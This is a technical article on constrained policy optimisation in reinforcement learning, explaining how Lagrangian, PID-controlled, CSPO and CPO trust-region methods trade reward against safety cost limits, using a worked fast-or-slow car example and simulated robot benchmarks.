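# Constrained policy optimisation when reward and safety requirements conflict

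## How reward and safety limits conflict in reinforcement learning

Constrained policy optimisation is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a measure of risk under a fixed limit. Engineers want it for machines that can cause harm while working, such as cars, robot arms and drones. The problem is hard because the actions that earn the most reward are often risky, so a training method needs a rule for which aim to compromise, and by how much.

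### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its surroundings (the state), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The policy is now usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each possible action, and training changes the network's parameters, written $\theta$. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, such as a single car trip.

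The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ a discount factor, normally a little below 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when an episode has no end, and it favours reward that comes soon: with $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The usual formulation discounts harm in the same way, so a collision a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a collision now. That is convenient mathematics and a slightly odd view of collisions.

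Improving a policy requires knowing which actions were better than the agent's usual behaviour. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory tutorial, defines the advantage of an action as $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows that policy. If a car's expected return is 20 from its current state, and 23 if it brakes now, braking has an advantage of 3.

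The policy gradient turns advantages into parameter changes. It is the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises $J$ fastest, and each update moves the parameters a short way along it: $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\nabla_\theta J(\theta_k)$, with $\alpha$ the step size. To estimate it, the agent runs $N$ episodes under the current policy and training averages over them:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{episodes}}\ \sum_t \hat A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

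Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. $V$ can't be computed exactly in a large problem, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the returns of past episodes. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the critic is used to make the gradient estimate less noisy. Constrained methods often add another critic to estimate future harm. The data come from the current policy, however, and OpenAI's *Part 3*, from the same tutorial, warns that after one step away from that policy, the function being optimised is no longer reliably linked to performance.

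### The constrained problem

Nothing so far mentions safety. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something dangerous happens, but then has to guess how large the penalty should be. It is often easier to state what is tolerable. The standard way of doing so is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a book about controllers that have to reach one objective while they keep others within bounds. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.)

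Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought the formulation to neural-network policies. Besides the reward, every step yields one or more costs $c_i$, separate numbers that record unsafe events or exposure to danger. Each cost has an expected discounted total and a limit $d_i$:

$$J_{C_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i .$$

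A policy is feasible if it meets all the limits. The task is to find the feasible policy with the highest $J(\pi)$. A higher reward does not make up for exceeding a limit, and a policy gets no credit for staying far below the limits.

When the model is known and the states are few, a linear program solves the problem outright. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, in which the unknowns are $x(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so every limit becomes a linear inequality. A car with cameras has far too many states for this method, so its training has to use gradients.

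### A car that can drive fast or slowly

Suppose that each trip is an episode with a single decision. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 0.4; driving slowly earns 6 at a cost of 0.1. The limit on expected cost is 0.2. If the car drives fast with probability $p$, then

$$J = 10p+6(1-p)=6+4p,\qquad J_C=0.4p+0.1(1-p)=0.1+0.3p .$$

The limit requires $0.1+0.3p\le 0.2$, so $p$ can be at most one third. Since reward rises with $p$, the best policy within the limit drives fast on one trip in three, at random, and earns $6+4/3\approx 7.33$ per trip on average. Always driving fast would break the limit, while always driving slowly would stay below it but earn about 1.33 less per trip than the best policy.

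A constrained Markov decision process may need a random policy, as in the car example, whereas an ordinary one always has a best policy that is non-random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why this matters when reward and cost are merged into a single reward with fixed weights. The merged problem is an ordinary one, so some non-random policy always solves it, but every non-random policy may be inferior in the constrained problem. In the worst case, banning randomness loses the whole difference between the best and the worst policy. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with $M$ limits requires at most $M$ more actions than a non-random policy uses. The car, for example, has one limit and needs one extra action. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows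 that $K$ limits never require random choice in more than $K$ states.

People might not accept such a car. The 2020 essay concedes that random choice is hard to defend where people ask for accountability, such as in autonomous driving. A passenger on the third trip bears a cost of 0.4, twice the limit, which is allowed because the limit applies to the average.

Averaging over all trips can also loosen the limit on public roads. Suppose half of the car's trips take place on a closed test track where speed has no cost. The average over all trips may still be 0.2, so the car may now drive fast on *every* public trip, because half of 0.4 is 0.2, even though the public road is no safer than before. This happens because the best policy in a constrained problem can depend on how often each starting state occurs, as the essay proves with a two-state example. In an unconstrained problem, one policy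 is best from every starting state.

### Three situations called conflict

People who write about this subject use "conflict" for at least three situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes the conflict is a real trade-off. In the car example, no policy that stays within the limit can earn a reward above 7.33. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.23 would allow another 0.4 of reward, and the limit would stop restricting reward once it reached 0.4. An algorithm can find the best policy within a given limit, but earning more than that policy does would require a different car or a different limit.

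Gradient conflict is a narrower idea, about one update at one setting of the parameters. Call the parameter change that raises reward fastest the task direction, $g_{\text{task}}$, and the one that reduces risk fastest the risk direction, $g_{\text{risk}}$. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, define the two as conflicting when their inner product is negative,

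$$\langle g_{\text{task}},g_{\text{risk}}\rangle<0,$$

or in other words when they form an angle of more than 90 degrees. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both vectors gives a score between $-1$ and $1$ that depends on the angle alone. At $-1$ they point in exactly opposite directions.

When $p$ is the car's only parameter, raising it increases both reward and cost. The direction that improves reward is $+4$ and the direction that reduces cost is $-0.3$. Their product is $-1.2$, and their cosine is always $-1$ because they are exactly opposed. Adding a second parameter, the gap to the vehicle ahead, can make it possible to improve both aims. If the task direction is $(1,0)$, which only increases speed, and the risk direction is $(-0.5,\,0.87)$, which reduces speed and widens the gap, their inner product is $-0.5$, so they still conflict. But a small step along $(0.5,\,0.87)$,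 which increases both speed and the gap, has a positive inner product with each direction and so improves both aims. Hao and colleagues prove that such a step exists whenever the directions conflict without being exactly opposed, provided that both objectives are smooth and the step is small enough.

Reward and safety gradients can be opposed before training reaches a real trade-off, because there may be policies it has not yet found that are better in both respects. They can also be opposed when the safety limit is not in danger. For example, a car that drives fast on one trip in ten has a cost of 0.13, well inside the limit, but its gradients are as opposed as they can be. The car should speed up. Requiring every update to reduce risk makes the problem stricter than the one Altman posed.

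Some limits cannot be met by any policy. If the car's limit is 0.05, even the slowest driving fails. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that a feasible policy exists, which is a common assumption in the theory. With one limit, the assumption is easy to check, at least in a small known model, by finding the policy with the lowest cost, regardless of reward, and seeing whether it meets the limit. Several limits may be impossible to meet together even when each can be met alone. Suppose that slow trips arrive five minutes late, fast ones arrive on time, and the operator wants average lateness of no more than three minutes. At least 40% of trips must then be fast, but the cost limit allows only 33%. Changing the update cannot resolve this conflict, so somebody has to relax a requirement. If the operator also rules out random policies, even finding out whether a feasible one exists becomes NP-hard,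 which means that no known algorithm answers the question efficiently for every large problem.

### When the limits have to hold

A claim that a training method is safe may mean that the final policy will meet the limits, that every policy during training will meet them, or that the agent will stay safe once deployed. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the first "safe convergence" and the second "safe exploration", and says that people often confuse the two.

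Safe convergence is enough when training takes place in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. It is not enough for the factory robot that Achiam and colleagues describe, which learns to assemble a product with people working nearby. In the experiments in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method that adjusts its penalty for violations as it learns broke the limit substantially during training from both of the starting penalties tried. The paper's own method and that of Achiam and colleagues stayed within the limit, and when they started from an unsafe policy, they recovered much faster.

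Guarantees of safety throughout training vary in strictness. Achiam and colleagues guarantee that each update *nearly* satisfies the constraints, with a bound on the worst overshoot. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) separates a relaxed setting, which allows small violations, from a strict one. The central-path paper reports a method that kept strictly within its limits during training and still ended with a high return, which challenges the common assumption that safety during training lowers the final policy's reward.

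A policy must also be safe in use, because users care about the trip they are on and roads may differ from the simulator. Kushwaha and colleagues describe constraints that must hold at every step, such as a car always keeping a minimum distance from other vehicles. An average cost of 0.2 does not guarantee that such a constraint holds at every step.

A car can be safe at this moment and still be unable to avoid a crash by braking. If it is travelling at 20 metres per second, ten metres behind a stationary lorry, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop, so it will hit the lorry unless it swerves. Hao and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the constraints now from the feasible set, the states from which a given policy will never violate them. The car has already left the feasible set, but a cost that registers only collisions is still zero.

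There are four main approaches to these problems. The oldest penalises cost using a weight, called the multiplier, that is adjusted during training. Trust-region methods restrict each update so that the new policy's predicted cost stays within the limit. A third group changes the direction of the update when the reward and cost gradients conflict, and a fourth leaves the policy unchanged but corrects unsafe actions as it runs. Advocates of these approaches disagree about which measure of risk to limit (average cost is one option) and how well the guarantees hold in tests. They also disagree about whether a policy exceeds its limit because of a poor critic, a badly chosen cost or a change in the environment since training.

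## Putting an adjustable price on violations

A fixed penalty for each unit of cost is hard to choose well. Achiam and colleagues tried three penalties on Ant-Circle, a simulated task in which a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1, the robot incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept its cost low but never learned to earn any reward. A workable penalty, if one exists, probably lies between the two, but an engineer could not have known that in advance.

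In the car example, with its limit of 0.2 on average cost, no fixed penalty works. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, a fast trip is worth $10-0.4\lambda$ and a slow one $6-0.1\lambda$. Below a penalty of 13.3, the fast trip is worth more, so the trained car always drives fast and breaks the limit. Above 13.3, it always drives slowly and earns less reward than the limit allows. At 13.3, both trips are worth 4.67, so every mixture of fast and slow scores the same, and training does not favour the best mixture within the limit, which is fast on one trip in three. In Ant-Circle, a heavy penalty may cause a further problem, because the robot could learn to stand still before it learns to run.

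### Letting training set the price

Lagrangian methods adjust the price during training. With one limit $d$, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe as the "price" of violating the constraint. Training alternates between an update of the policy and an update of the multiplier:

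$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\big(\nabla_\theta J-\lambda_k\nabla_\theta J_C\big),\qquad
\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

The price rises while cost is above the limit and falls while cost is below it. The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly.

Much of the appeal is practical. The policy update is ordinary reinforcement learning with $r-\lambda c$ in place of the reward, so an engineer can add a limit to almost any existing algorithm. Training can start from an unsafe policy, and nobody has to guess the penalty. (If no policy can meet the limit, the price simply keeps rising.)

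There is also a good theoretical reason to expect the right price to exist. For any price, let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. It can't be lower than the best reward available within the limit, because a feasible policy pays no net charge and may get a credit for staying below. The lowest value of $D$ is therefore an upper bound on that reward, and the difference between the two is called the duality gap. For the car,

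$$D(\lambda)=\max(10-0.2\lambda,\ 6+0.1\lambda).$$

This falls until $\lambda=13.3$ and then rises. Its lowest value is 7.33, which equals what the best policy earns, so the gap is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds in general if rewards and costs are bounded, some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the search covers every possible random policy. Expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, so the proof works instead with the shares of time that the linear program uses. Averaging the shares of two policies always gives the shares of some third policy. The car's best policy earns 6 under a limit of 0.1 and 8.67 under 0.3, so some policy must earn at least the average, 7.33, under a limit of 0.2. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the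 limit, which rules out a gap.

The theorem lets us search over one price for each limit instead of over every possible policy, which is a much smaller search. $D$ is also convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The right price also measures how sensitive the reward is to the limit. A price of 13.3 means that loosening the limit by 0.01 would raise the reward by about 0.13.

Real training only roughly satisfies the conditions. If a neural network can match any policy to within an error $\epsilon$, Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\epsilon$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. They concede that the networks in use can't match every policy, because they mostly output only a distribution's mean, and sometimes its variance. Their convergence result also assumes that training gets close to the best policy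 at each price. In their small test, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they solved for the best policy exactly, but shrank more slowly when they took a single gradient step at each price.

The theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a probability can lie anywhere in a range, and shows a duality gap that disappears only when the range is reduced to a single value. So an engineer who wants a limit to hold under every plausible model of the road can't rely on the 2019 result.

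### Why cost swings around the limit

A zero gap means that the right price gives the right *value*, but training may still end with the wrong policy. Suppose the car's price starts at zero with $\eta=10$, and in each round the car takes whichever action is worth more at the current price.

| Round | Price | Action | Cost | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0, 2, … 12 | fast | 0.4 | +2 each round |
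| 8 | 14 | slow | 0.1 | −1 |
| 9 | 13 | fast | 0.4 | +2 |
| 10 | 15 | slow | 0.1 | −1 |
| 11 | 14 | slow | 0.1 | −1 |
| 12 | 13 | fast | 0.4 | +2 |

The car breaks the limit for seven rounds before the price is high enough to slow it down. After that, rounds 9 to 11 repeat forever. One round in three is fast, so the average cost is 0.2 and the average reward is 7.33, both exactly right. But no single round has a good policy, because the policy from a fast round has twice the permitted cost and the policy from a slow round earns only 6. Training ends with one of these two policies, depending on the round in which it stops.

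Neural networks add a delay, because a policy takes time to change after the multiplier does. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) measured this delay in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a task where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much of the rest as possible in another. At about iteration 382,000, a multiplier passed the level at which behaviour should change, but the policy didn't switch until about iteration 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the swings larger. Achiam and colleagues saw the reverse problem on Ant-Circle. Cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run at about iteration 350, then rose faster than the multiplier could follow. On simpler tasks, starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept cost down but could substantially reduce reward.

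Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that ties at the right price are common, not limited to small examples. At a fixed price, some non-random policy is always among the best, so if the best policy within the limits is random, a non-random policy must tie with it at the right price. In their task, every policy ties at the right prices, so knowing those prices doesn't help determine what the agent should do.

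The usual guarantees avoid this difficulty by applying to a mixture, which means storing every policy that training has produced and picking one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing the policies takes a lot of memory and that the chosen one may break the limits badly. How much the second objection matters depends on how often a policy is picked. If the car picks again before every trip, it drives fast on a random third of its trips, but if a manufacturer picks once for each car it sells, a third of its cars will always drive fast.

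### Keeping the price running, or settling on one policy

One remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier after training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the policy the current multiplier as an extra input and train it to act well for every value. In use, the multiplier then tracks the accumulated excess over the limit, so the car drives fast once, slowly twice, and so on. They prove that the long-run averages of a single run meet the limits with probability one, and that expected reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far one step can be from its requirement. In a larger test, the policy had to monitor four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements.

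This requires measuring cost while the policy is in use, and the guarantee is weak over short periods. Once the price on violations has fallen to zero, the car will make seven fast trips in a row before it slows down. Reducing $\eta$ from 10 to 1 tightens the guarantee on reward but lengthens that run to 67 trips.

The other remedy is to change the objective so that training settles on one usable policy, a property called last-iterate convergence. The augmented Lagrangian method of Lu and colleagues does so by adding a squared penalty. When cost is near or above the limit, the objective becomes

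$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)-\frac{\rho}{2}\,(J_C(\pi)-d)^2,$$

with $\rho$ the strength of the penalty. At a price of 13.3 the first two terms are the same for every mixture of fast and slow, and the squared term is smallest when cost is exactly 0.2. Driving fast one time in three is now the only best policy. Training can get there quickly, too. With $\rho=100$ and a starting price of zero, the best policy drives fast on 78% of trips and exceeds the limit by 0.133. The classical update raises the price by $\rho$ times the excess, to 13.3, and the next policy is the right one.

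Larger problems are harder. Lu and colleagues prove that their final policy comes within an error $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and of the limits, but their bound on the work required grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64. On simulated robots, their method did about as well as the plain multiplier method and the trust-region method of Achiam and colleagues. That is encouraging for an algorithm with a proof, but performance alone gives no reason to switch to it.

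A bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation, also breaks the tie. With a bonus of 0.5 per unit of entropy, a price of about 14.5 makes one fast trip in three the car's single best policy, and a small error in the price changes the mixture only slightly. In the experiments in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), the standard method swung back and forth and its last policy violated the constraint, while a regularised version and an "optimistic" one settled close to the best policy. Many of the early proofs required that an episode could start in any state, which few real tasks allow. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, removed that condition for a method that, after a careful start, updates the policy once per price. They also cut the exponent from 6 to 3.5, so halving the error multiplies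 the bound by about 11. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) extends such guarantees to agents that have to explore as they learn. All of these results concern convergence to a safe policy and do not guarantee safety during training.

### A controller for the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, deal with the swings during training. They point out that the ordinary multiplier update is what control engineers call integral control. It adds up past errors, so the price is still at its peak when cost has already come back down to the limit, and it then pushes cost too low. The standard cure in engineering is a PID controller, which also responds to the present error and to its rate of change:

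$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\big).$$

- $\Delta_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the present excess over the limit. This proportional term raises the price as soon as cost goes over and removes the increase as soon as cost returns.
- $I_k=\max(0,\ I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)$ is the accumulated excess, as in the ordinary method. Without it, cost could settle permanently a little above the limit.
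- $\partial_k=\max(0,\ J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1}))$ is the latest increase in cost. This derivative term can raise the price while cost is still below the limit but climbing, and it ignores decreases.

Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives back the ordinary method.

The car shows why the proportional term calms the swings. Let $p$, the probability of driving fast, change smoothly at the rate $4-0.3\lambda$, and let the price change at the rate $a(0.3p-0.1)$, where $a$ is a constant. Differentiating the first rate and substituting the second gives

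$$\ddot p=-0.09\,a\,\big(p-\tfrac13\big),$$

the equation of a spring without friction, so $p$ swings around one third and never settles. A proportional term of strength $b$ adds $-0.09\,b\,\dot p$ to the right-hand side, which is friction. Reward and cost are straight lines in this example. Where they curve, the curvature can supply some friction of its own.

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards that often lie between the robot and its goal. In DoggoButton1, a task for a four-legged robot with 12 joints, the cost oscillated under the ordinary method at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and adding a proportional term with $K_P=1$ damped the oscillations at all four. In DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50, they varied the integral gain $K_I$ widely, with four runs per setting. Proportional control removed most of the oscillation for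 gains above $10^{-4}$, and reward stayed fairly high for gains below $10^{-1}$, so the usable gains spanned a factor of a thousand. This wide range matters because the right gain is about as hard to guess as the right penalty.

A very high integral gain can also stop the swings without the other terms. In DoggoButton1, however, a gain of 0.1 made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the final reward. The derivative term removed the overshoot that remained under both ordinary and proportional control. On another task, where the experimenters raised the cost limit from 10 to 35 during training, the term made cost approach the new limit gradually.

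The paper's other fix deals with reward scale. Multiplying every reward by 10 raises the car's correct multiplier from 13.3 to 133, and a controller tuned for 13.3 will adjust far too slowly. Stooke and colleagues therefore scale the cost gradient by $\|\nabla J\|/\|\nabla J_C\|$, so that a multiplier of 1 always gives reward and cost equal weight. With this scaling, learning on a simple navigation task looked almost the same whether they divided the rewards by 10, left them unchanged or multiplied them by 10.

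### Using the steepness of the constraint

A PID controller responds to how large a violation is but not to how far the policy has to move to end it. Where cost changes steeply with the parameters, a small step may be enough, and a large one will overshoot. Where cost is nearly flat, the same small step achieves little. CSPO, short for Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, takes this into account. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, start from the smallest parameter change that would bring cost back to the limit if cost were a straight line. Writing $g=J_C-d$ for the excess, it is

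$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g .$$

A car that always drives fast has an excess of 0.2, and its cost rises by 0.3 for each unit of $p$. The formula gives a change of $-0.2/0.3\approx-0.67$, which lowers $p$ from 1 to one third. If the slope were 0.6, the change would be half as large.

In training, estimates of $g$ and its gradient are noisy, so CSPO aims to remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the excess, between 0 and 1. It does so by adding a correction to the usual multiplier:

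$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\frac{\alpha\,\max(0,g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The correction disappears as soon as the policy is back within its limit. It therefore leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged, and the ordinary multiplier can adjust slowly in the background. One weakness is visible in the formula: the correction doesn't grow with the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 raises the right price tenfold and leaves the correction as it was, so its influence may depend on how the code scales rewards.

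Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs each. On all four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. On PointGoal, for example, its reward was 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while PPO-Lagrangian, the ordinary multiplier method built on the PPO algorithm, had a reward of 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. But on HalfCheetah, a running task, CSPO's reward was 2,008, while another method that also stayed within the limit reached 2,871.

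The clearer gain is in recovery time, the average number of training epochs (20,000 steps each) that a violation lasts.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 5.0 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 26.3 | 9.3 | 3.2 |

APPO is the most informative comparison because it adds a squared penalty much like CSPO's but ignores how steep the cost is. It achieves most of CSPO's improvement over PPO-Lagrangian, and it recovers faster than CSPO on three of the nine tasks. Accounting for steepness therefore seems to help, but less than having an immediate penalty. CSPO is also designed to recover more slowly where the cost is steep. On a humanoid running task, it took 6.2 epochs to recover in steep regions and 2.3 in flat ones.

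The PID controller did surprisingly badly in this comparison, earning 6.4 on PointGoal, less than a third of PPO-Lagrangian's reward. Stooke and colleagues had found that proportional control preserved reward, but they chose their gains by hand for their own experiments, so unsuitable gains are a plausible explanation. CSPO also needs tuning. Belouadah and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for running, and a version that adjusts $\alpha$ automatically did not consistently earn more.

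CSPO also starts correcting only after a violation has begun. Its recovery on PointGoal is quick for these methods, but it still spends an average of about 62,000 training steps above the limit before recovering.

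## Keeping every policy update within the limit

The methods in the previous section correct a policy after its cost has exceeded the limit, which may be too late for the factory robot that Achiam and colleagues describe. An agent that keeps learning after deployment can't wait until the end of training to meet the limit, because its training never ends. If every policy stays within the limit, engineers can also stop training at any time and still have a usable policy. Achiam and colleagues built Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy within the limit. It predicts the cost of each new policy before the agent runs it.

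### Predicting the cost of a policy nobody has run

Ideally, each update would search near the current policy $\pi_k$ for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the limit. The difficulty is that the agent has only run $\pi_k$, so it has no data on what any other policy costs. An exact formula for the difference exists:

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi_k)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big].$$

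$A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the cost advantage, which is the usual advantage with cost in place of reward. $d^{\pi'}$ is the discounted share of time that the new policy would spend in each state, which nobody knows yet. CPO uses the old policy's share, $d^{\pi_k}$, instead. This gives a prediction called the surrogate cost:

$$L_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big].$$

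A surrogate reward, $L_R$, has the same form. At $\pi_k$, the surrogate cost has the same value and slope as the true cost, so it is accurate for small changes, but it does not account for how changes combine. If a new policy takes a mountain road more often and also drives faster there, the surrogate includes the effect of each change separately but leaves out the effect of driving faster on the additional trips.

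CPO therefore restricts the search to a trust region, which it defines by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This number measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The full update is

$$\max_\pi\ L_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_C(\pi)\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta,$$

where $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence over the states that $\pi_k$ visits. With $\delta=0.01$, a car that drives fast on 10% of trips can raise that share to about 14.5% in one update. In the one-decision car example the surrogate is exact, because no later states exist. CPO would raise the share step by step, stop at one third and stay there, whereas the plain multiplier method alternates between fast and slow.

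### Computing the step

A neural network has too many parameters to solve this problem directly, so CPO simplifies it. Let $x$ be the change in the parameters, $g_r$ and $g_c$ the gradients of the surrogate reward and cost, and $e=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ the excess over the limit, which is negative for a policy inside it. For a small $x$, both surrogates are nearly straight lines. The KL divergence and its slope are zero at $x=0$, so its leading term is quadratic:

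$$\max_x\ g_r^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad e+g_c^\top x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^\top Hx\le\delta .$$

The matrix $H$, called the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly each parameter change alters the action probabilities. Geometrically, the allowed steps form an ellipsoid with a slice cut off by the cost limit. The solution, if one exists, is

$$x^*=\frac1\nu\,H^{-1}\big(g_r-\lambda g_c\big),$$

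where $\nu$ sets the length of the step and $\lambda$ is again a price on cost. The Lagrangian methods carry their price over from one update to the next. CPO calculates a new one every time, as the lowest price at which the predicted cost meets the limit. Solving the dual problem, which has only these prices as unknowns, is much easier than searching over $x$. With $m$ limits it has $m+1$ unknowns, however large the network is, and with one limit Achiam and colleagues give a formula.

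Take two parameters, with $g_r=(1,0)$, $g_c=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $H$ the identity matrix, so that the trust region is a circle. Let its radius be 0.2 and let the policy's cost be 0.06 below the limit. Without the limit, the best step is $(0.2,\,0)$, which adds 0.12 of cost, twice what is available. Any step has a part along $g_c$, which changes the cost, and a part at right angles to it, which doesn't. The part along $g_c$ can be at most 0.06 long, which leaves $\sqrt{0.2^2-0.06^2}\approx0.191$ for the other part:

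$$x^*=0.06\,(0.6,\,0.8)+0.191\,(0.8,\,-0.6)\approx(0.189,\,-0.066).$$

Reward rises by 0.189 instead of 0.2, while the added cost halves. The price $\lambda$ is about 0.35.

Now suppose that the policy is already 0.3 over the limit. The largest cost reduction within the circle is 0.2, so no allowed step gets back to the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as possible:

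$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_c^\top H^{-1}g_c}}\;H^{-1}g_c=(-0.12,\,-0.16).$$

This lowers reward by 0.12 and leaves the policy 0.1 over the limit. If the gradients stay the same, the next update can use the ordinary formula again. Its step, $(0.079,\,-0.184)$, removes the remaining excess and raises reward by 0.079.

Because the linear approximations can be inaccurate, CPO checks the proposed step against the sampled data. It uses a backtracking line search to shorten the step until the surrogate cost and the KL divergence are acceptable.

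The matrix $H$ is too large to invert, so CPO approximates $H^{-1}g_r$ and $H^{-1}g_c$ with conjugate gradients, an iterative method. Belouadah and colleagues regard these matrix computations as the main drawback of trust-region methods and note that simpler methods often perform as well. Timings in *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) suggest that computing time is a weak objection, at least for small networks. On one navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian took more than ten times as long per update as CPO, probably because it runs up to 40 rounds of gradient steps on each batch of data.

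Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. They limit $c+\Delta$ instead of the cost $c$, where $\Delta$ is a second learned network's estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. A car closing in on a stationary lorry would then incur cost before hitting it. This also helps learning, because a cost that appears only in a crash provides very little information for the gradient.

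### The Circle and Gather experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of simulated task, Circle and Gather. Circle includes the Ant-Circle task from the previous section, where the circle has a radius of 10 and the four-legged robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends more than 3 units to either side of the centre line. The best it can do within the limit is to run along the arcs near the middle and cut straight across between them. They also trained a humanoid on Circle. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The version with a point-like agent has two apples, eight bombs and a limit of 0.1, or roughly one bomb in ten episodes.

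CPO came close to enforcing the limit on every task, and on the two point-agent tasks its cost followed the limit almost exactly. A method with an adjustable multiplier usually ended within the limit but did not stay there during training, even though Achiam and colleagues gave it the same trust region and line search as CPO. CPO earned comparable reward, so its caution sacrificed little reward in these tasks.

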